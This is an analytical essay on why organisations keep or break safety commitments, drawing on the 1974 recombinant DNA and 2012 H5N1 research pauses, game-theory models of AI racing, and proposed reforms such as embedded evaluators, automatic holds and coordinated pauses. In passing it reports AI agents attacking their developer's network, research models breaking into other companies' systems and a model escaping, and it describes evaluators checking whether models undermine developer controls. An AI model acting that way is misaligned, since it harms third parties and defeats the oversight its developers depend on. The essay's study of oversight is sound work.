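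In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Their usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and spread. Paul Berg, a biochemist, had joined DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial genes. He put off further work with the combined DNA after a colleague raised this danger.

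On 26 July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) in *Science*. They asked researchers worldwide to join them in postponing two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two pioneers of recombinant DNA, so the request applied to some of the scientists with the most to lose from a delay.

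The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Most agreed to resume the work under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned into formal guidelines in 1976. Some of the rules were precise, such as the requirement that certain experiments use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

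Berg wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that the pause was "universally observed", although many scientists disliked it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase. Neither explains how anyone checked. The claim is plausible, because a scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results, but a laboratory could have secretly done a forbidden experiment.

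The pause was probably easier to keep because it was narrow and researchers expected a meeting early the next year to reconsider it. Scientists also had selfish reasons to comply. Berg acknowledged that those at Asilomar had a stake in writing the rules themselves, and NIH, which paid for most of this research, could withhold money. These reasons may well have mattered as much as conscience. The danger seems to have been a false alarm, since Berg reports that scientists have done hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

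### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread easily between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets as a stand-in for people. That December a US advisory board urged the journals Science and Nature to leave out key details because somebody could use them to make a weapon.

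On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security* lists signatories from the United States, China, Japan and several European countries. US agencies that funded such research also agreed to observe the pause. Fouchier admitted that the organisers had worried that a government might move to stop the work, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012).

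The pause lasted 369 days. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing it until authorities had clarified the safety conditions for further work, and the researchers agreed. By October, the three organisers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had settled their conditions and that it was unreasonable to wait for all of them.

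Forty scientists declared the pause over on 23 January 2013, although the United States and Japan were still reviewing their rules. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) quotes the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, who called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. Nature agreed that such an assessment was missing. The scientists had met their stated aim of allowing time for discussion and for governments to review their policies, but had left open whether the benefits of the research outweighed its risks.

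As in 1974, outsiders mostly had to take the researchers' word that they had complied. A few months after the pause ended, a team in Harbin, China, published a study of 127 hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus. Hualan Chen, one of the team's scientists, had signed the pause. CIDRAP News' *Study: Lab-made H5N1-H1N1 viruses spread in guinea pigs* reports that the team said it had finished all the experiments before the pause began. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the pause had no inspectors or shared records to confirm it.

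Kawaoka may well have given up nothing by pausing, because his funders would probably have stopped him anyway. His work remained on hold after January 2013 while US agencies finished their guidelines. But NIH did not pay for all of Fouchier's H5N1 research, and he planned to restart the part it did not fund within weeks of the pause ending. He had therefore held back at least some work that NIH's funding rules did not block, though he may still have feared action by his own government.

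| Case | Grade | What seems to explain it | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 YR4, warnings | Kept when it cost little | The data were already public | Years of rehearsal |
| 2024 YR4, mission planning | No grade; the guidance allowed delay | Planning was expensive and could wait | None needed |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | No grade; no treaty yet | Secrecy, until Sweden detected the fallout | None needed |
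| Fukushima, 2011 | No clear grade; Japan reported under the voluntary article | The accident was impossible to hide | Japan would have reported anyway |
| Ruthenium-106, 2017 | No grade; no country has admitted a release | The source could deny it and gained by doing so | Levels were too low for the duty to apply |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Kept under pressure, on the scientists' word | Narrow scope and a meeting already in prospect | Fear of outside rules and lost funding |
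| H5N1, 2012–13 | Kept under pressure, on the scientists' word | Leading rivals stopped together | Funders or governments would have stopped the work |

### Promises made after the discovery

Scientists agreed to both research pauses after they knew what they had found. A precommitment is harder to keep, because the people making it don't yet know what they will have to give up or who will be ahead when it applies. When the 2012 pause began, Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm. They published both studies in full during the pause, so they still got credit for the discovery, although they gave up a year of follow-up work.

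The two pauses are therefore good evidence that competing researchers can stop together when a danger is fresh in their minds, but weaker evidence that an AI company will keep a promise it wrote years earlier. OpenAI also decided on its 2026 training pauses after something had gone wrong, but it stopped alone, whereas the flu researchers' main rivals had signed the same letter.

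## Why do people break a protocol they agreed to?

Most protocols, unlike the biologists' pauses, are promises made years before they have to be kept. Someone who made such a promise sincerely can still have good reasons to break it when the time comes.

### A promise that stops paying

Suppose an AI developer promises to halt training if a model reaches a dangerous level. If people believe the promise, the developer gains 30 units of benefit from easier hiring and friendlier regulators. It estimates a 30% chance of having to halt, in which case it would lose 50 units. The promise is worth making even if the developer intends to keep it, because the expected net gain is 30 minus 30% of 50, or 15 units.

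By the time a model reaches the level, the developer has already collected the 30. It would lose 50 by halting but only 20, in reputation, by breaking its promise, so it carries on. If staff and regulators can work this out in advance, they won't believe the promise, and the developer gets nothing instead of the 15 it would have gained if it had been unable to break it.

The plan that was best when people agreed to it can stop being best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency. One example in the classic account, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), is a government that does not want houses on a flood plain. It could say that it will never build levees there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the sensible thing to do, and people who foresee this build anyway.

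People can break a protocol they agreed to even when they are far-sighted and their interests don't conflict. The policymaker in Kydland and Prescott's model weighs the whole future correctly at every step and still does worse than one bound by a good rule, because today's decision cannot change what people expected yesterday. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, noted that this problem arises even in a society where all households have identical tastes. Putting wiser people in charge of an AI company would therefore not be enough to make its promises reliable.

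### When silence is cheaper

A purely self-interested person who discovers a danger will report it if the loss from reporting, R, is less than q times H, where q is the chance that somebody exposes the concealment and H is the penalty for being exposed. If R is 100 and H is 400, they will report only if q is above 25%. If q is 5%, as it might be for a test result on a company's own servers, H would have to exceed 2,000. The number of lives a warning would save doesn't affect their choice, because they ignore the benefit to others.

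Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, modelled how governments decide whether to report an outbreak. Reporting can bring medical help, but it also tends to bring trade sanctions. In an early draft, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (2007), a government reports only if the help saves it more than the sanctions cost. Suppose an epidemic would cost the country 300, and help would cut the chance of one from 40% to 10%. The help is worth 90, so sanctions of 100 would keep the government from reporting, however much its neighbours would suffer. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic itself cost the country. Travel bans on countries that report promptly raise the expected cost of reporting for the next government.

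Better tests may not lead countries to report more outbreaks. When a test is very reliable, a positive result alarms trading partners more, and they respond with harsher sanctions. A country that reports nothing also looks safer than it would with a less reliable test, so its partners worry less. Both changes give a country more to lose by reporting. Sanctions based on the fear of an undetected outbreak have the opposite effect, because a country already under sanctions has less to lose by reporting.

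People seem less likely to break a protocol when they are more likely to be caught. In the meningitis data from Laxminarayan and colleagues, reporting fell least where outbreaks were hardest to hide.

Malani and Laxminarayan thought that companies reporting defects in their own products faced a similar problem, since the government may reward honesty but cannot stop customers and investors from leaving. AI developers are in the same position, because they risk little by publishing a vague test score, while a clear one could lead the government to order the model offline. More accurate tests for dangerous capabilities could therefore make developers less willing to share results, unless somebody also makes sharing less damaging to them.

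### Choosing not to know

A developer can also avoid reporting a danger by not looking for it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. If it does and nobody notices, there is a 10% chance of an accident that costs the developer 200. Leaving the model untested therefore costs 4 on average. Testing costs 2, and quietly fixing any problem the test finds costs another 5, for an average total of 3. The developer therefore tests the model out of self-interest.

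If we add a protocol that triggers a hold costing 50 when the developer finds the capability, the average cost of testing rises to 12. The developer now prefers not to run a test that it would have run without the protocol.

A company that wanted to avoid a high score would rarely cancel its tests, because people would notice. It could more easily test late, or make fewer attempts to bring out the model's best performance. Some of Anthropic's early tests left out basic methods for doing so, although nobody has shown that the company wanted a low score. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company weakened its tests deliberately or was rushed or inexperienced.

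### An alarm that is probably false

Even a developer that tests thoroughly may not know whether its model is dangerous. Suppose 5% of new models are above a danger threshold, and a test flags 95% of those but also 10% of the models below the threshold. Among 1,000 models, the test would correctly flag about 48 of the 50 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. A flagged model would therefore have only about a 33% chance of being above the threshold.

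An executive can then truthfully say that the alarm is probably false, but whether to act on it still depends on the stakes. If a hold costs the company 50 and ignoring a true alarm would cost it 120, the hold is worth it to the company only when the chance of real danger is above 42%. If ignoring a true alarm would cost the public 5,000, the same hold is worth it to the public at any chance above 1%. Between 1% and 42%, the executive and the public can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to hold.

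A second positive test would raise the chance to about 83%, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. If both scores are too high because the answers were in the model's training data, the second test adds very little. A second test also takes time, and the developer may carry on working in the meantime.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy, described a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. He expected developers to spend a long time there, and thought a company that paused alone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

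Karnofsky also wrote that he had felt enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the capabilities that would have triggered a pause. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but someone under that pressure is not well placed to judge. His admission helped his case for changing the policy, but it is still valuable because companies seldom say publicly that a safety rule was distorting their assessment of risk.

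### When neither will stop alone

Competition can make a developer carry on even when it is sure the danger is real. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a careful pace and a faster, riskier one. The model also works for two companies, with pausing as the careful option.

Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser 20. If both companies make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the other wins 20% of the time. If either or both race, the risk of disaster lowers each company's expected payoff by 40. In each cell, company A's result comes first.

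| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| **A races** | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

If B pauses, A gets 60 by pausing and 44 by racing. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and −4 by pausing. Each company would pause if the other did, but not alone. This is a coordination problem, and the companies can get stuck in either the top left or the bottom right corner.

If the expected loss from disaster is only 10, two companies that pause still get 60 each, while two that race get 50 each. A company that races against one that pauses gets 74, leaving the other with 26. This is now a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused.

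The boundary between the two games is the amount a company gains by racing against a careful rival. In Abraham and colleagues' notation, this is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where x is the careful side's chance of winning, A is the winner's payoff and B is the loser's. Here it comes to 0.3 × 80, or 24. If the expected loss from disaster is below 24, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, and even a trustworthy promise from the rival to pause gives a company no reason to do the same. If the expected loss is above 24, such a promise is enough reason to pause.

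The further the disaster cost is above the boundary, the less one company needs to trust the other. With a disaster cost of 40, A should pause only if it is more than 60% sure that B will. That threshold falls to 30% at a cost of 80 and rises to 96% at a cost of 25. A coordination problem just above the boundary is therefore nearly as hard to solve as a prisoner's dilemma.

Writers on AI disagree about which model from game theory fits developers and governments, partly because they disagree about the danger. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), calculates that if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see a problem of trust. They argue that the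 assumptions used to justify a race, such as a decisive military advantage for the winner, imply that the race itself is extremely dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, an effect that a table of simultaneous choices leaves out.

A state must fear catastrophe far more to pause alone than to pause alongside its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for two states racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that each state will pause alongside the other once losing control of the AI is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but will pause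 alone only when it is about 8.9 times as bad.

Trust doesn't help if one side is well ahead and the other sees a pause as its chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues found conditions in which the leader pauses and the side behind races regardless. Karnofsky thinks the AI industry is in roughly this position. He argues that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't describe it, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

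Competitors who meet repeatedly have another reason to hold back, since each can punish the other later. That threat weakens as the end of the race approaches. The multi-round version of Abraham and colleagues' model gives the returns from ordinary progress along the way a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that nobody reaches the final breakthrough in a given round. The weight falls from 19 when p is 95% to 1 when p is 50%. Developers who believe the breakthrough is close therefore have little future cooperation to lose, at the time when a pause may matter most.

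Decisions that are each sensible can also add up to a bad outcome. In the game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. Over a whole race, players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Players who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, which is less than 59 once the risk of ruin exceeds about 13%. A company that judges each release separately could exceed that risk without noticing.

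The table includes only shared danger. If racing also causes a company private harm of more than 24, such as when its own agents attack its network, that company does better by pausing alone. This may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026, which seems to contradict the idea that neither will stop first. It may also be why both found it easier to stop after incidents than because a model had crossed a threshold.

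### Rewriting the rule

Most organisations that write a protocol can also amend it, and a promise to follow it is weak if amending it does less harm to the organisation than complying. Suppose a developer would lose 50 by observing a hold and 60, in reputation, by openly breaking its promise. It would keep the promise. But if it could rewrite the rule first and lose only 15, it would do that instead.

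When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026, one commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another said the old policy was very clear about when Anthropic would pause. Both had a point, because the text was clear and Anthropic was free to replace it. A third said many people had relied on the promise, including when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics.

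Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic could have kept its promise and then invoked the clause about careless rivals, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its own model added little risk even when it added a lot. Karnofsky argued that a change at the last moment would have sent rivals a worse signal than an early, principled one. He is probably right, but an early change is also easier for a company to get away with, because there is no dangerous model yet to alarm anyone.

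### When breaking the rule is right

Some departures from a protocol are good decisions. Economists used to favour discretion for this reason. As *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains, they argued that a central bank free to choose could always do what a good rule would have required, so the rule added nothing. Kydland and Prescott showed that this overlooked the value of being believed in advance, which matters even when a policymaker understands the economy perfectly. Their argument does not show that a rule written before the facts are known is better than a decision made afterwards.

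Karnofsky defends discretion because he came to think that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had expected. Anthropic's old policy had led it to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, and he worried that this drew attention away from ordinary security. He added that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may satisfy its wording but ignore its purpose.

He thought the policy worked better against jailbreaks because that goal was ambitious but achievable, while the requirements for more capable models were so daunting that the sense of urgency disappeared. On his evidence, rules work well when the people writing them know enough to set a reachable target. This is a reasonable argument against badly chosen rules, but a weaker one for trusting a company's judgment when a good rule would be expensive.

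Whether a strict rule is better than executive discretion depends on how often the rule is right and how biased the executives are. Suppose that wrongly holding a safe model does society 20 units of harm, and wrongly releasing a dangerous one does 100. A strict rule holds every model that sets off the alarm. Executives who decide case by case never hold a safe model, but because of commercial pressure they hold only 30% of the dangerous ones. On these figures, the rule does less harm if more than about 22% of alarms are true. At the 33% in the earlier example, the average harm per alarm is 13 units under the rule and 23 under discretion. If only 5% of alarms are true, it is 19 under the rule and 3.5 under discretion.

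A company that departs from its rules to correct mistakes in them should sometimes lose money by doing so, and this is one sign of sound judgment that outsiders can look for. If rules are as likely to be too lax as too strict, ten corrections in a row would all save the company money by chance only about once in a thousand times. Anthropic looks better on this measure than its rewritten rules alone suggest, because it also withheld Mythos and delayed a training run when no rule required it.

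A reason is also more credible if somebody wrote it down long before the trigger than if it first appears in the week of a launch. Karnofsky says he had pushed for Anthropic's change for about a year, which counts in his favour. But he also says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the expensive thresholds within two years, so they already had a motive for it.

The most persuasive evidence is agreement from people who have seen the same facts and have nothing to gain. Astronomers could provide this for the decision to delay planning a mission to asteroid 2024 YR4, but few people outside an AI company can do so for an unreleased model. A good outcome is much weaker evidence, because a reckless decision to ignore an alarm will turn out fine 19 times in 20 if the chance of disaster is 5%.

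## What would make a protocol more likely to be kept?

Outsiders could more easily judge an AI company's reasons for departing from its rules if they saw the same evidence as the company. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and in September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Other proposals deal with delay, rewritten rules, fear of reporting and competition.

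### Evaluators inside the company

On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four groups of embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research explained in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developer's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar problems. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

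Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited chains of thought. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, and it will say publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

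OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Under Apollo's terms, a finding cannot be removed just because it is unfavourable. Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models, but the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive its full report.

The biggest weakness of these terms is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. An evaluator who discovered a dangerous capability in a model months before its release could tell the board but not the public. Giving the board the results is still valuable, because under OpenAI's 2025 framework it no longer receives safety reports automatically.

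NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible groups, but agreed that it had not kept the pledge. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture with what it calls "employee-like access", according to CyberScoop.

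Evaluators can reveal that a rule was broken but usually can't enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal for regulation could not block a release. American nuclear plants also have resident inspectors, but they work for the regulator, and a plant's owner can't turn them away. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole, as long as it has a limit.

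### Deadlines that run out automatically

OpenAI has no deadline for confirming a dangerous capability, so it can keep testing a model for weeks while other work on the model continues. An automatic deadline would start running when a test score passed a set level. If nobody showed within, for example, 14 days that the alarm was false, a hold would begin without anyone having to order it.

Whether a protocol is kept depends partly on what happens when nobody acts. In the United States, a company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, so inaction favours the company. Under Project Zero's deadlines, inaction works against the vendor, because the flaw becomes public unless the team makes an exception. An AI protocol should follow Project Zero, because the company that holds the evidence also gains from delay.

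A company could still avoid starting the countdown by calling a high score preliminary. The countdown should therefore start when the test finishes, with an embedded evaluator or a published hash establishing the date. Automatic systems can also fail, as OpenAI's shutdown did on 20 September.

### Rehearsals and cheaper holds

A rehearsal might have revealed that fault before a model escaped, but OpenAI gave safety drills lower priority in 2025. In a useful drill, a company would stop a real training run without warning, time each step and publish the result. It would lose some computing time, which is probably why it would be tempted to practise on paper instead.

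Planning can also make a real hold less disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues described several responses to a dangerous model already in use: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use it, removing features, banning some uses, and shutting it down. In one of their scenarios, a company discovers that people are using its model for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. It follows an existing plan and limits every customer's use, except for emergency services and similar customers it approved in advance. Such a plan gives executives an option between cutting off everyone and doing nothing.

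Practice makes people faster, but it doesn't change what they gain or lose by stopping. In exercises, space agencies had usually started planning asteroid missions early, but they waited when they faced a real asteroid, 2024 YR4. The measures O'Brien and colleagues describe also require the developer to control access to the model, so they are of little use once anyone can download it.

### Notice before a rule changes

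A company could be required to publish the new wording of a safety rule 90 days before loosening it. The old wording would still cover any model that triggered it during that time. Similarly, American federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. A 90-day notice requirement would have postponed the change until 12 August, so Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or delay the launch. OpenAI promises to explain changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days of making them, which would not stop it from narrowing a standard just before a release.

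Only loosening a rule should require notice, so that companies can tighten one at once. But people will disagree about which changes loosen a rule, and Anthropic called its own change minor. Notice also wouldn't stop a company that plans ahead. Anthropic could have announced the end of its pause promise in November 2025 and still dropped the promise the following February. Even so, notice is one of the easiest of these reforms to adopt, because a company needn't wait for rivals or legislators.

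### Making it safer to report

Companies and governments may hide a danger because reporting it would harm them more than staying silent. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. An AI developer could get similar protection. If it reported a dangerous capability on time, the government could not use the report to fine it, and sharing the details with the right agency would not breach export controls.

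Compensating developers for reporting a danger would help more. If reporting costs a selfish developer 100 units and getting caught hiding the danger costs 400, a payment of 60 for reporting would make it report whenever the chance of getting caught is above 10%, instead of 25%. The subsidised meningitis vaccine in Africa worked partly like this.

Paying AI companies to report would also reward them for building dangerous models. Voters might object to compensating Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public, according to the Associated Press. Such a company would probably value protection from an unpredictable shutdown more than the money. Paying employees would make more sense, because they can lose their careers by speaking up. Under American securities law, whistleblowers already receive a share of large fines.

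### Pausing only if rivals pause

A company that would stop if others did may continue because it fears being the only one to stop. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing" to solve this problem. A developer whose model fails an agreed set of danger tests would stop the relevant work, and other developers would hear about it and stop similar work. The developers would study the capability, add precautions, and resume only after meeting an agreed safety standard.

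A protocol would be safer to sign if it bound each company only once enough rivals had signed too. The Paris climate agreement took effect this way, after at least 55 countries responsible for at least 55% of emissions had joined. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a company can benefit from signing, because if it refuses, its rival will race too. Companies that sign would still gain by cheating, so someone has to check that they comply.

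If a protocol can't take effect until everyone joins, each party has a veto. The treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it has not taken effect in the thirty years since it opened for signature. A pause among AI companies would need to require fewer members, perhaps only the four or five companies with the most capable models.

Competition law is another obstacle, since one of its purposes is to stop rivals from agreeing to supply less. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter American developers from cooperating even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. Alaga and Schuett considered having one auditor test several companies' models and requiring all the companies to pause if any model failed, but that might still count as an agreement between competitors.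 They also considered a legal duty to pause, which would be legally safer for the companies because obeying a law is not collusion. Developers can already ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

Company leaders have shown some interest in a coordinated pause. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September. By 30 November, however, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and arguing for slower development instead.

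### Shared thresholds

At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI can surpass human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

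Developers would first agree on a series of capability thresholds. A company approaching one would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going further. The first check would be whether people can monitor what the model does. These rules would be stricter than the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose its own threshold. A company that stopped would also know that its rivals faced the same rules.

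OpenAI wants to judge progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity for industry limits, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026).

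Perplexity is useful because developers can measure it during training, before a model can do much on its own. But scores depend on the text used for testing, so companies would need a common test that none of them had trained on. Two models with the same perplexity can also pose very different risks if one has had more training in hacking or has better tools. OpenAI sensibly proposes using other tests as well, but this would bring back some of the judgment that a shared number was supposed to remove.

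OpenAI has not said where the first shared threshold would be or how a company would pass the check (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), or who would verify the result (*OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Until companies settle these points, a shared threshold is hardly more binding than the thresholds they already have.

### A legal power to stop

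Amodei wants Congress to give the government the power to stop dangerous models, because one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the plan. A developer would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model for biological, cyber and other serious dangers. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block the model's release, internal use or further training.

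Amodei also wants evaluators inside every frontier company and limits on how fast AI improves itself. CyberScoop reports that he considered two ways to slow the whole industry. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards caught up. He prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safeguards sooner. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was necessary.

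In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked only for a power to block or deter deployment, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026), covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. By November, Amodei wanted the power to extend to training, which would have covered the months when OpenAI's research models were breaking into other companies' systems.

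A draft bill that Anthropic prepared would have allowed the government to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Officials would have to predict that harm, and a company's lawyers could dispute every estimate.

A law applies to a company's domestic rivals and can't be rewritten by the company, advantages that no company's own protocol can provide. It also fits Anthropic's reasons for abandoning its pause promise in February, since Anthropic had objected to stopping alone. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. That suspicion is fair for rules with high fixed costs, but the June framework would exempt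 most smaller companies.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and say they want to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Lotz reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than any federal law in most areas.

### The same 90 days under two protocols

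Suppose a company's unreleased model passes a test for breaking into well-defended computers. The left-hand column shows what could happen under a voluntary framework with no deadlines. The right-hand column shows the same case under a protocol that combines an outside trigger with a pause that continues only if rivals join. All the events are invented.

| Day | Voluntary framework | Outside trigger and conditional pause |
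|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff see the score and begin a report | An embedded evaluator sees the score too, and the clock starts |
| 1 | Training continues | The company tells a government agency and stops making the model more capable |
| 7 | The advisory group asks for more tests | The company publishes the type of capability, the date and the next deadline |
| 14 | Tests continue | A second test is positive, so the hold continues automatically |
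| 21 | A rival launches a similar model | Enough rivals confirm that they have stopped similar work, so the training pause continues |
| 45 | The company raises its threshold to just above the model's score | Software makers receive reports of the flaws that the model found |
| 60 | The company releases the model | The evaluator finds a hole in the safeguards |
| 75 | Outsiders discover what the model can do | The repaired safeguards pass, and training resumes |
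| 90 | The company promises to review its framework | Any hold still in place would end, unless the agency renewed it and published its reasons |

The company in the left-hand column may not have broken any rule. A more careful company could do much better under the same rules, as OpenAI did when it announced its first warning about Astra within a day. But under those rules everything depends on the company's leaders, who by day 21 have a strong reason to be less careful.

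If too few rivals had joined by day 21, the training pause would have lapsed, though the company would still have needed adequate safeguards before release. It would therefore have paused alone for at most three weeks. This compromise protects the company from falling far behind, but it lets everyone resume training a dangerous model because one rival refused to stop.

False alarms account for some of the delay. If a third of first alarms are true and the tests are as accurate as in the earlier false-alarm example, an independent second test would clear about 62% of flagged models on day 14, and only about 3% of the cleared models would be dangerous. If the remaining holds lasted the full 90 days, the average alarm would stop work for 43 days. That is a long delay, and better tests would reduce it more than any change to the rules could.

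### The case against binding rules

On these figures, about one in six models that test positive twice would still be safe. Holding those models back would delay useful work, including finding flaws for defenders to fix. A company that relied on its own judgment instead of the protocol might release the safe models sooner, but it would also be tempted to release some dangerous ones.

Rules written into law are also hard to correct. Anthropic found within three years that several of its thresholds were ambiguous or poorly targeted. It could change them in a day, while Congress might take years to amend a law. A law could instead let an agency set the thresholds and require it to review them every six months, but that would give the agency more discretion and companies less certainty.

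An agency that can stop training could also use that power to punish a company whose leaders criticise the government, or let a favoured rival continue. The government's sudden removal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how arbitrary such a decision can seem to the company. Anthropic warned against overly broad regulatory power that month, and Amodei wants decisions to follow a defined process so that officials can't make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Published reasons, a right of appeal and an expiry date would help, but they would also take time, and OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first warning. A workable law would probably let the agency impose a short hold immediately and require it to justify anything longer.

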